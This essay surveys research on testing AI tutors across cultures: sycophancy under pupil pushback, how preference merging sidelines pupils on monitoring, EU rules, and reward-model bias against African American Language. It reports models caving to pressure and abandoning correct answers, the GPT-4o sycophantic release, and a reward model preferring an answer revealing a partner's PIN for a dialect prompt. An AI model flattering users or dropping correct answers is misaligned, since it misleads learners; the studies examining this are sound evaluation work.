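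OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. Developers who judge a tutor by pupils' ratings could easily make the same mistake, since a pupil may give a thumbs-down to the reply that finds the error in her proof.

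This is a company's own account, written a week after the release. The release included several changes, so the account can't show how much the ratings contributed. It also concerns merging reward signals, not merging the preferences of people with different values.

### Tutors under pressure

Tutoring needs its own tests, because a pupil often can't tell that the tutor has given way. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a set of 360 misconceptions in six subjects, from mathematics to economics. A simulated pupil states the misconception, the tutor replies, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The researchers score only the second reply, and the table shows how often that reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

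| How the pupil pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical jargon from the wrong context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models failed about 14% of the time overall, so that figure alone would not have shown how they differed. The appeal to authority resembles the case of the pupil who trusts her teacher, because a tutor that gives in is both deferring to the classroom and agreeing with the pupil.

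Kasneci and Kasneci accept the objections that tutors should often follow a teacher's conventions and that strong correction can discourage some pupils. They count a warm, cautious or deferential reply as a failure only if the tutor gives in to pressure and backs away from a correction that the lesson requires. This is a sensible boundary for a tutor that serves many communities, because people can disagree about how to tell a pupil that she has misunderstood force and motion, but the physics isn't a contested norm.

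The same two models also judged the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own, although the researchers counted 322 of them as failures. The researchers read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found 520 failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found ten more. If that share holds for the unchecked replies, the true failure rate is closer to 23% than 14%, though 98 is a small sample.

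The pupils in this benchmark have no stated country or type of school. Pokharel and Agrawal come closer to a cultural comparison by varying the language. They asked three models the same 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets in six languages, then challenged the answers. They call it "true sycophancy" only when a model abandons a correct answer, because a model that was wrong from the start may not know the answer in that language.

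The small model Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese on one dataset, and 63% in English and 25% in Japanese on a second. GPT 5.4 mini abandoned between 14% and 30% in every case, and on the second dataset it did so most often in Japanese. The models therefore didn't consistently defer more in the languages of supposedly deferential cultures. The questions were factual, so the results can't show how the models would advise a pupil about a teacher.

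The practical lesson is to test a tutor in each language separately and record its answer before applying pressure. The choice of remedy may also matter, since asking the models to reason through the question reduced sycophancy more than telling them to resist pressure did.

### How blunt a tutor should be

Tone has no answer key, so its rating depends heavily on who judges it and on what scale. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared 2,444 replies that expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models gave to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. The models were more polite than the experts and generally pressed pupils less for accuracy and reasoning. Among replies to the same pupil, the more polite ones tended to score lower on quality.

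The quality score adds up four ratings, for whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, gives guidance and makes the next step clear. It gives no credit for tact, even if tact keeps a discouraged pupil working, so the score alone is not enough to favour bluntness.

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people with teaching experience to compare excerpts from a human tutor and a tutor built on a language model, without telling them that either was a machine. Five people judged each of the 210 pairs. The raters favoured the model-based tutor for empathy, conciseness and scaffolding, which means helping a pupil reach the answer herself. Its lead in engagement was not significant.

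Agreement among the judges was low. Their ratings of the four qualities were also correlated, so asking about each quality separately may not be enough to get independent judgements. Both studies used models that are now old, so their findings about scales and judges are more useful than their rankings of tutors.

### GPT-5.1's views on education

*How AI Systems Think About Education* directly measured the preferences of GPT-5.1, a commercial model. The study turned each of the panel's 48 principles into three scenarios: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 then chose between every possible pair of scenarios ten times, with the order reversed in half of the trials.

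The study fitted a utility model to the choices, in which each scenario has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal curve, while σ(·) in the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-5.1's preference in 92.79% of the 10,296 pairs. The same pairs were used to fit the utilities, so this figure measures how well one scale summarises the choices, not how well it would predict new ones. The 99.78% transitivity is still striking, because random choices would score about 75%.

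For GPT-5.1, false balance (presenting unequal claims as equally credible) scored −6.28 on a scale that ran from −9.65 to +6.62, while separating facts from opinions scored +5.15. On the related question of whether AI should transmit values or stay neutral, 52.9% of the experts thought both were important, 29.4% preferred transmission and 17.6% neutrality. That question differs somewhat from the issue of false balance, since a tutor can refuse to give a fringe theory equal time and still stay neutral on whether pupils should defer to elders.

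The study also concludes that GPT-5.1 took a side on emotional support. Scenarios about emotional matters won 60% of their comparisons, more than those in any other area. Only 5.9% of the experts preferred AI to give emotional support directly, while 47.1% preferred it to notice stress and refer the pupil to a person, and 47.1% said both had a place depending on context. The 60% seems weaker evidence than the study suggests. The emotional scenarios also cover topics such as curiosity, and the figure averages scenarios that follow a principle with scenarios that contradict it, so an area with milder contradictions would score higher. It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would comfort a distressed pupil instead of referring her to a counsellor.

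A more basic limit of forced choices is that GPT-5.1 could pick only "A" or "B", so it couldn't answer that the right approach depends on the pupil, as nearly half of the experts did about emotional support. The choices also can't show how it would behave over a long tutoring conversation, or whether it would choose differently in Hindi or for a school in Brazil.

### Who defines good tutoring

Developers who train a model specifically to teach have to define good teaching, and two recent projects left much of that work to other language models.

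Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained mathematics tutors with DPO on 29,390 preference pairs. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a mistaken solution, and GPT-4.1 wrote a worse version, for example by introducing a factual error or giving away the final answer. No teacher chose between the two replies. The criteria for a good reply also determined whether the tutor should contradict the pupil, because a reply that says only "Nice try" fails for not identifying the mistake.

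A group of ten professors and master's and PhD students in language technology then compared the tutors' replies. They preferred the best DPO tutor to GPT-5 in 19 of 35 dialogues (54.3%), which is too few to show that either was better. They preferred the DPO tutor to its pre-DPO version in only 35.3% of cases, although they could also call a tie. The clearest gain came from the earlier stage of training on example dialogues, which produced a tutor they preferred to the base model in 67.6% of cases. Even a clear preference would have been weak evidence of what teachers, parents or pupils want, because the judges came from a university field that builds such systems.

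Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, scored whole tutoring conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, emotional support and Socratic guidance (teaching through questions). Google's Gemini-3-Pro supplied the labels for their reward model. To check the model, two teachers compared 300 pairs of conversations. The model matched their judgement on 82% of the pairs, but on only 69% of those where the conversations were close in quality.

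Chang and colleagues argue that averaging the scores lets the quality whose scores vary most dominate. Their training method generates several conversations about one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each quality, it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, then combines the qualities. The table applies this to three invented conversations and two qualities.

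| Conversation | Guidance | Support | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | +0.35 |

Plain averaging favours conversation 1 because the guidance scores vary much more than the support scores. Rescaling gives the two qualities similar influence and favours conversation 3.

Chang and colleagues take the claim about domination from earlier work and don't measure it directly. When they added the rescaling, their tutor's average score rose from 88.6 to 91.0, and more than half of the gain came from giving away fewer answers. This supports the claim only indirectly, and the scores came from their own reward model.

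PEARL merges scores for different objectives, but the arithmetic would be the same if each score came from a different community. A community whose ratings ran from 10 to 90 would outweigh one whose ratings stayed between 40 and 60. Rescaling the ratings would give the two communities similar influence, even if the second's ratings were close together because its members hardly cared. Equal weights, PEARL's default, are also a judgement, because they count an encouraging tone as much as accuracy.

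### A matched-setting test

To see how a tutor treats different communities, developers can keep the problem fixed and change the school. This adapts the design of Kasneci and Kasneci, who held the misconception fixed and varied the pressure.

1. Write about 40 situations in which a pupil asks about something her teacher said. In some the teacher is right, in some the teacher is wrong, and in the rest the point is open to interpretation, such as the causes of a war. Write each one for a pupil who trusts the teacher and for a pupil who doubts the teacher.
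2. Add one clause that names the setting, such as "at my school in Chennai" or "at my school in Leeds", and keep a version without it. Include at least two kinds of school in each country. Leave the language unchanged at first, then repeat the test in the local language as a separate comparison.
3. Collect about 20 replies to each version. Record separately whether the reply supports a challenge, whether it tells the pupil that she is wrong, and how blunt it is.
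4. Recruit pupils, parents and teachers who know that kind of school from the inside. Ask them what a good tutor should do before they see any replies, then have them rate the replies on each of the three questions.
5. Report the results for each group, with the disagreement inside it.

Suppose the tutor supports an open challenge about 80% of the time in each of two settings. In the first, 85% of local raters accept that advice, and in the second, 45% do. The average of 65% looks tolerable but describes neither group. With 50 raters in each setting, the margins of error are about 10 and 14 points, so a 40-point gap would be clear but a 10-point gap would not.

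The three measures need different standards. If the tutor corrects a mistake about fractions less often when the pupil mentions Chennai, that is a fault whatever the raters prefer. If its advice about challenging a teacher changes with the place name, the change could be appropriate or could reflect a stereotype. If local raters split evenly but the tutor always advises deference, it has treated a country label as a description of the pupil. A language model can help sort the replies, but people should check a sample, including some that the model passed.

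A poor result would not show that merging annotators' preferences caused it, and none of these studies isolates the effect of merging them. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, the DPO tutor learned from pairs that no person had labelled, PEARL merged objectives rather than annotators' preferences, and the GPT-5.1 study examined a finished model.

Developers with annotators from two communities could test whether merging their preferences causes a tutor to fail one group. They would train three tutors from the same starting model, using the same pairs of answers and equal numbers of labels. One would learn from the first community's labels, one from the second's and one from a mixture. If each single-community tutor satisfies its own raters but the mixed one fails one group, merging is the likely cause. If all three fail the same group, the developers should first check the starting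 model and the answers annotators had to choose from.

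## Checking how a tutor handles the monitoring of students

A tutor can store everything that pupils type, so it can monitor them as well as advise people about monitoring. The norm comes up in at least five decisions:

- A pupil pastes in an essay that looks copied. The tutor can report it to the teacher, raise it with the pupil or ignore it.
- A pupil writes that she can't sleep and dreads coming to school. The tutor can alert a counsellor, urge her to talk to an adult or keep the message private.
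- A parent or teacher asks to see a pupil's chats. The tutor can show the full log, give a summary or refuse.
- A head teacher wants help setting up software that tracks pupils' screens or eyes. The tutor can draft the plan or first ask whether the school needs it.
- A pupil asks how to object to such software. The tutor can help her write to the school or explain why she should accept it.

People can accept monitoring in one of these cases and reject it in another. A parent may want an alert if his daughter talks about harming herself, but not want her teachers to read what she tells a tutor about home.

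Some mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose 3 essays in 100 are copied, and a tutor catches all three but also flags 5% of the honest ones. About five of its eight reports would accuse an innocent pupil. These errors may not affect all pupils equally. Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Examining the Examiners*, cite a study of 357 students in which exam software flagged Black students and students with darker skin more often than others.

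### What students, teachers and parents accept

Viberg, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of students' views in *Cultural Differences in Students' Privacy Concerns in Learning Analytics*. They surveyed 762 university students in Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United States about learning analytics, the use of data on students' activity to improve teaching. The survey measured how risky students thought it was to reveal personal information, how much control they felt they had, how worried they were, how much they trusted their university with the data and how much information they held back.

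Students generally trusted their universities. German and Swedish students were the most trusting and least concerned, while American students saw more risk and felt less in control. South Korean and Spanish students gave similar answers on all five measures, although Viberg and colleagues describe the two cultures as significantly different.

Viberg and colleagues measured each student's own cultural values. Students who scored higher on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, saw more risk and held back more information, though they also felt more in control. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a community that values deference to teachers also wants teachers to read pupils' chats. The survey covered adults and their university's use of data, so we can't infer from it whether a 13-year-old would accept a tutor that forwards her messages to her parents.

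Most of the detailed evidence on specific methods concerns exam proctoring, in which software or a person watches candidates through their computers. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people in the United States in 2024, repeating a 2020 survey of 102 students reported in *Examining the Examiners* (2021). Both surveys asked people who had taken proctored exams to rate their comfort with each monitoring method. The 2024 respondents were more comfortable with eye tracking, browser-history checks and webcam recording, among other methods. The share who thought proctoring struck an acceptable balance between privacy and honest exams rose from 41% to over 70%.

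The researchers attribute the change to convenience and growing resignation. Differences in the respondents' ages may also explain part of it, since 72% of the 2020 respondents were aged 18 to 24, compared with about 9% in 2024. Hutchinson and colleagues found no difference between students and non-students, but only about a fifth of their sample were current students. Being comfortable with proctoring is also different from consenting to it, and 97% of respondents in the 2020 survey said their university had required them to take a proctored exam.

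A small change in wording can greatly change how many people approve of monitoring. In *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test*, 45.2% of students approved of proctoring, but 77.1% approved when the question added that proctoring would guarantee no delay to their studies. Preference pairs are probably sensitive to wording too. An answer that presents monitoring as the only way to keep an exam on schedule is likely to win more votes than one that also mentions the option of a supervised room.

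Liu and Yang, education researchers in Wuhan, surveyed 760 university students and found that social influence, meaning other people's opinions, also helped to explain the students' acceptance of proctoring.

If a tutor reports cheating, people also need to agree on what cheating is. In *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026), 262 computing students at a Canadian university and 48 at a Korean one judged uses of generative AI. They were asked whether a student had "acted unethically" and whether the behaviour was "against the rules at my institution". The two groups differed strongly on both questions, while year of study made no detectable difference. Because the study covered only one course at each university, local rules could explain the gap as well as culture could. Either way, a tutor that applied one standard to both groups would sometimes report students for things their classmates consider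 acceptable.

Evidence from schools is much thinner. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) showed storyboards of possible classroom AI to 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany. The two groups disagreed about data sharing, trust in AI and the social and emotional side of learning with it. Their existing relationships also shaped how they wanted to use the technology. The sample is too small to represent Germany, but the study suggests the same rule on access to logs could feel quite different in two classrooms in one school.

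Who sees the data also matters. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research in which students accepted sharing exam data with their instructors but had significant concerns about outside companies. An annotator who reads only that the tutor "shares the log" can't tell who receives it, so prompts about log access should name the recipient.

*Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), a review of research on AI tutors, found studies of students, teachers and industry professionals but none of parents or school administrators. There seems to be no large cross-country survey of what school pupils and their parents think about attention tracking or access to tutor logs.

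### Language models compared with teachers in 55 countries

Developers might try to fill these gaps by asking a language model what people in a given country think. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against answers from 278,383 teachers in TALIS, the OECD's international teacher survey.

Teachers rated five possible benefits and five possible risks of AI in education on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only one item, that AI "jeopardises the privacy and security of student data", directly concerned privacy. Another, that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own, touched on cheating. On average, about four in ten teachers agreed with the privacy item and seven in ten with the cheating item, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*.

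Tao and colleagues gave the same ten items to four models, each at a higher and a lower level of reasoning. They first told each model to answer as a primary or secondary teacher, then repeated the test with a country added, such as "from Sweden". When no country was named, all the models overstated the benefits that teachers saw. Most also overstated the risks, and GPT-5.2's risk score was higher than any surveyed country's.

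The table shows the results for the five risk items when the prompt named a country. The average error is the typical distance from a country's mean on the four-point scale. The rank correlation shows how well the model ordered the countries by perceived risk, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Reasoning | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | higher | 0.15 | 0.29 |
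| Claude 4.5 Haiku | lower | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | higher | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | lower | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | higher | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | lower | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 Fast | higher | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast | lower | 0.11 | 0.29 |

A model can have a small error and still be poor at distinguishing between countries. With lower reasoning, Claude's answers were close to the average teacher's but barely reflected which countries were more worried. GPT-5.2 ordered the countries better, but its answers were much further from their actual scores. Gemini with lower reasoning did well on both measures for risks, but its average error for benefits was 0.70.

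Naming the country helped little. It significantly reduced the error on risks only for GPT-5.2 with higher reasoning, from 0.425 to 0.402, and it made both versions of Claude worse. For benefits, Gemini's error fell most, from 0.82 to 0.70 with lower reasoning and from 0.56 to 0.50 with higher reasoning. Tao and colleagues note that they wrote all the prompts in English while teachers answered in local languages, which may have hidden some of the models' knowledge. Newer models may also do better.

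The audit is only indirect evidence about monitoring. It averages the privacy item with four other risks, so the results don't show how closely any model matched teachers on privacy. A teacher can also worry about data leaks and still want to read every student chat, so concern about data security is not the same as opposition to monitoring.

Even an accurate model of teachers' views could mislead developers about students, so a country's teachers can't stand in for its students. Sweden was among the countries where teachers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, while Swedish students were among the least concerned in the learning-analytics survey. The two surveys covered different technologies at different times, so their results don't contradict each other.

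### When the person watched has no vote

A preference label records the view of the person comparing the answers, who is often not the person the school will monitor. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed instructors on how comfortable they would feel using each method "to monitor students". In the surveys of test-takers, people reported how comfortable they felt when the software monitored them. A dataset that stored both answers as "comfortable with eye tracking" would lose this difference.

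The groups can also care about different things. *Adoption of AI-based proctoring platforms* surveyed 464 students, 464 parents and 464 professors. Privacy and fairness concerns affected only the students' acceptance of the software. The professors had reservations too, since they saw no teaching benefit in it. But a developer who hired parents and professors to speak for students would probably have missed the students' main objections.

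Suppose a teacher asks a tutor what a pupil wrote during a homework session. One answer shows the full log, and the other summarises which topics the pupil found hard but keeps her words private. The developers hire 90 teachers and 10 pupils to choose between the answers.

| Invented annotators | Prefer the full log | Prefer the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 90 teachers | 63 | 27 |
| 10 pupils | 2 | 8 |
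| All 100 | 65 | 35 |

In the next table, everyone's preferences stay the same and only the weight of each group's labels changes. For the last column, we assume that the starting model gives both answers equally often and is trained at β = 0.1.

| Weight on each group | Prefer the full log | Fitted lead | Policy shows the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers only | 70% | 0.85 for the log | 99.98% |
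| As hired | 65% | 0.62 for the log | 99.8% |
| Half teachers, half pupils | 45% | 0.20 for the summary | 12% |
| 25 pupils to one teacher, as in a class | 22% | 1.27 for the summary | almost never |

In the second row, the pupils are outvoted, but their labels remain in the data. Developers who recorded each annotator's role can find the disagreement and give the pupils' labels more weight. In the first row, the data has no labels from pupils, so a different voting rule or a separate reward model for pupils would not help.

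Giving pupils' preferences the most weight isn't obviously right. A pupil who asks a tutor to keep a dangerous secret may need an adult to know, and a bullied classmate may be safer if the school can read messages. Teachers and parents have duties of care that pupils don't. These are good reasons to let adults decide some cases, but developers should make that choice openly rather than leave it to the mix of annotators they happen to hire.

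Ratings from ordinary users could also make a tutor sycophantic about monitoring, because teachers would rate its replies about setting up surveillance and pupils would rate its replies about objecting to it. As with deference, developers can test for this by giving the tutor paired prompts about the same software, one from a head teacher and one from a pupil. Teachers, parents and pupils should each rate both sets of replies.

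No published study seems to have measured how merging teachers' and pupils' preferences affects how a tutor handles monitoring. The claim that merging could make a tutor too willing to monitor is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from surveys in which teachers and pupils disagree.

### Where the law has already decided

Some answers shouldn't be put to annotators at all. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a webcam tool that labels pupils as bored or anxious. It probably doesn't cover a tutor that detects distress in a pupil's typed words, because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that only tracks where a candidate looks during an exam is probably also allowed under this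 ban, as long as it doesn't infer emotions.

The Act allows AI that detects forbidden behaviour during tests but classes it as high-risk. Its developers and the schools that use it will have duties such as managing risks, keeping records and ensuring human oversight. These rules will apply to education from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of August 2026, under the agreement announced in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards and support. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

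If a head teacher in Lyon asks for a webcam system that detects boredom, most annotators may prefer the answer with the most detailed plan. A reward model trained on their labels would favour helping a school break the law. Developers should remove such answers from the comparison and enforce the ban with a separate rule. The high-risk duties, by contrast, govern how a school may use exam monitoring but leave open whether it should.

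National and regional rules can add limits. According to datenschutz notizen's *Online proctoring and data protection in Germany and France*, German states have different rules on remote exams, and Bavaria allows online proctoring only under strict conditions. A tutor told only that a university is in Germany may therefore give the wrong advice.

In Singapore, by contrast, the education ministry runs a national learning platform with an AI assistant that guides pupils through questions, and the OECD reports that teachers can read pupils' conversations with it. This access is a feature of the platform, and the OECD doesn't describe it as a legal requirement. If a pupil asked whether her chat was private, a tutor on that platform would still have to tell her that her teacher can read it, even if most annotators preferred a reassuring answer.

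## Checking whether a tutor pushes pupils toward standard language

A tutor takes a position on deference or monitoring only when the subject comes up, but it takes one on language whenever it answers a pupil who doesn't write in the standard variety. Suppose a pupil writes, "My mom be working late, so I cook for my brothers." In African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, "be" means that her mother often works late. If the tutor changes "be" to "is", the sentence becomes about tonight. The tutor could also leave the sentence alone, or show her how to write "usually works late" in an essay.

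### The case for correction and the case against

Some families and teachers want tutors to teach standard forms and correct nonstandard ones, because examiners and employers reward standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) cites the linguist Peter Trudgill, who says that speakers of standard dialects have more economic opportunities because those dialects are officially favoured. Lisa Delpit, an American education scholar, argued in 1988 that teachers should spell out the rules of the dominant culture to children from outside it, because knowing the rules makes it easier to gain power.

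There is evidence that such teaching can work. In an experiment that Howard Fogel and Linnea Ehri published in 2000, 89 Black third- and fourth-graders learned standard forms in one of three ways. Pupils who practised rewriting AAL sentences in standard English, with feedback, later used the forms more than pupils who had only read them in stories, or who had read them and heard the rules explained.

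Opponents of correction say it treats a dialect with its own consistent grammar as bad English, and that pupils hear it as a judgement on their families. In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers, affirmed students' right to their own varieties of language. Ann Piestrup's 1973 study of first-grade classrooms in Oakland, California, supports part of this case. Children whose teachers kept interrupting to correct their dialect tended to read less well and to use more dialect. Piestrup observed existing classes, so the teachers may have differed in other ways.

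The two studies are compatible because practising a second variety in a writing lesson is different from having a teacher interrupt your reading. Neither study can settle whether a family should want the writing lesson.

AAL speakers themselves disagree about what they want from software. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which some were frustrated at having to switch to mainstream English to get good results. It also cites a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A tutor that always replied in AAL would therefore displease some of the pupils it was meant to respect.

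People on both sides can still agree that a tutor should understand the pupil and give the same mark for the same science.

### What reward models do with AAL

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models in three ways. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language (AAL). Some rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and others changed spellings to match pronunciation.

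The first test measured how often each reward model gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 did worse in African American Language (AAL), by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was significant for 12. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. If developers trained a tutor on such scores, pupils who write in AAL could get worse answers, whichever variety of English the tutor replied in.

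This test assumes the original human labels still hold after translation. Mire and colleagues found no obvious problem with this assumption in a limited check, but they didn't ask AAL speakers which answers they preferred.

In the second test, each reward model scored the same text in both varieties. On the machine-translated pairs, all 17 gave mainstream English higher scores. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the average gap divided by a measure of spread) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which is moderate to large. The researchers repeated the test on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. On these pairs, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Nine models scored AAL significantly higher, six scored mainstream English significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference.

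The machine translations may explain part of the contrast. In the study that introduced the spelling rules, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated translated posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model could give such text a low score because it is awkward. The human-written pairs are social media posts without prompts and look little like the answers that reward models usually score. On these posts, nine of the 17 models still gave lower scores to texts with more AAL features, so the human-written data doesn't rule out a bias against AAL.

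The third test compared scores after AAL prompts with scores after mainstream prompts. After AAL prompts, all 17 reward models scored mainstream replies higher than AAL replies, with effects of 0.34 to 0.85, so they would not encourage a tutor to answer pupils in their own variety. After mainstream prompts the effects were 0.39 to 0.96, so the prompt's dialect made little difference. This test also used the machine translations, so it needs repeating with natural AAL.

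Optimisation with a small β would amplify even a narrow lead for mainstream replies. Most starting models probably write in AAL far less than half the time, so preference training could keep replies in mainstream English just by leaving the odds unchanged.

### The same answer after two versions of a question

Yang found smaller effects, and their direction varied by model. The study tested ten reward models from three developers on 1,200 reasoning questions, each written in both standard American English and AAL. The correct answer was the same for both versions, so its score should have been the same too. Eight of the ten models had a significant gap. Five scored the answer higher after the standard question and three after the AAL question.

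The direction of the gap also changed with the task. With scores pooled across the reward models, answers about algorithms scored higher after questions in standard English, while answers about logic and planning scored higher after questions in AAL. Mathematics showed no significant gap. None of these effects exceeded a d of 0.25.

Yang then scored individual word fragments as replies to a question about "the greatest thing ever", the method Christian and colleagues used to study inherited values. Fragments found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts (d of about 0.27). This seems to be weak evidence of a bias toward dialect, because the fragments aren't paired by meaning. Two of Yang's examples, "lil" and "regardless", differ in much more than dialect.

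The studies changed different parts of the conversation, which affects what their results can imply for a trained tutor.

| What the researchers compared | Where the dialect changed | What a gap could change in training |
|---|---|---|
| A better and a worse answer (Mire and colleagues) | Prompt and both answers | The content of answers to pupils who write in AAL |
| Two versions of one answer (Mire and colleagues) | Answer | The variety that the tutor writes in |
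| One answer after two versions of a question (Yang) | Question | Nothing, in the ideal case |

The last row holds because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the trained policy. Yang's gaps would matter more if a developer used the scores directly, for example to filter out conversations that score below a cut-off.

Together, the two studies support the claim that reward models respond to dialect even when the meaning hardly changes, but not that they apply a fixed penalty to AAL. Only *Rejected Dialects* provides evidence that reward models steer tutors toward mainstream English, and most of that evidence comes from translated text.

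It's also unclear how much of this comes from annotators. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets behind the reward models and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. But Yang found that even before preference training, base models predicted AAL text less accurately than matched standard text. Finished models also solved fewer problems when the question was in AAL. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, got 91.1% right in standard English and 88.0% in AAL. In nine smaller models, AAL questions lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while random typing errors and machine translation lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

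### Other languages and other Englishes

Reward models also rank answers less accurately outside English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 models. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3% of their accuracy on average. Trained reward models and models trained with DPO each lost more than 8%, and the worst lost over 13%. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell least on reasoning questions, which have checkable answers, and more on general chat. A tutor's tone and advice are more like the chat questions than the reasoning questions.

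An evaluator's accuracy can stay high while its scores shift from one language to another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight evaluators score the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores, and English got the lowest average from the trained reward models. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single cut-off for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did.

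A school that used such scores to grade essays in several languages would grade pupils writing in English more harshly. Separate cut-offs for each language would help, but Zhou and colleagues show that mixing two languages in one text can defeat them. In a test with Hindi text surrounded by English, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English, and the share of texts that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

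Translation quality may affect both results. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators translated the benchmark, but Gureja and colleagues, who built it, say they used Google Translate and then had people check the output. They also found that better translations improved accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues link the higher scores to uncertainty, because evaluators tended to score text higher when they predicted it less well. That pattern can't hold for all dialects, since models also predict African American Language (AAL) less well than standard English, yet machine-translated AAL got lower scores. Developers therefore can't use results for Hindi or Ukrainian to guess how a reward model will treat a variety of English.

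An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared how models handled varieties of English at successive stages of training. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers and had to name the secret word from the hints. Before post-training, accuracy differed by about 1 point between the groups. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points, because accuracy rose for all groups but most for Americans.

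Most of the gap appeared during instruction tuning on example answers. For one model, that stage added 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning changed much less. Three of the four chat models also learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the study provides little evidence about merging the views of different people.

Ryan and colleagues also found that the Starling reward model scored the United States higher than 99.4% of other countries, but the language model trained against it didn't seem to pick up the bias. Testing a reward model can therefore show developers which biases to look for, but they still have to test the tutor itself.

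Pressure toward one standard can arise in any language. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train tutors for ten African languages, including Yoruba and Swahili. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the preferred answers, and smaller models wrote most of the rejected ones. Native speakers checked the dictionaries behind the data and a sample of 100 texts per language. People learning Yoruba presumably want a tutor to correct them, but in this design the standard for correct Yoruba is largely Gemini's usage.

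### How suggestions change people's writing

A tutor can also change a pupil's style by suggesting the next few words, without correcting anything. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, such as a description of a favourite festival. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions leaned Western, often offering "pizza" or "sushi" as a favourite food and "Christmas" as a favourite festival.

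Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans, and about half of the Indians' final text came from the AI. They also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks than Americans did. Indians who had suggestions wrote more like Americans than Indians who didn't, and some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider would. The participants were adults who wrote English well enough to work on an English-language website. Pupils still learning to write in English might rely on suggestions more.

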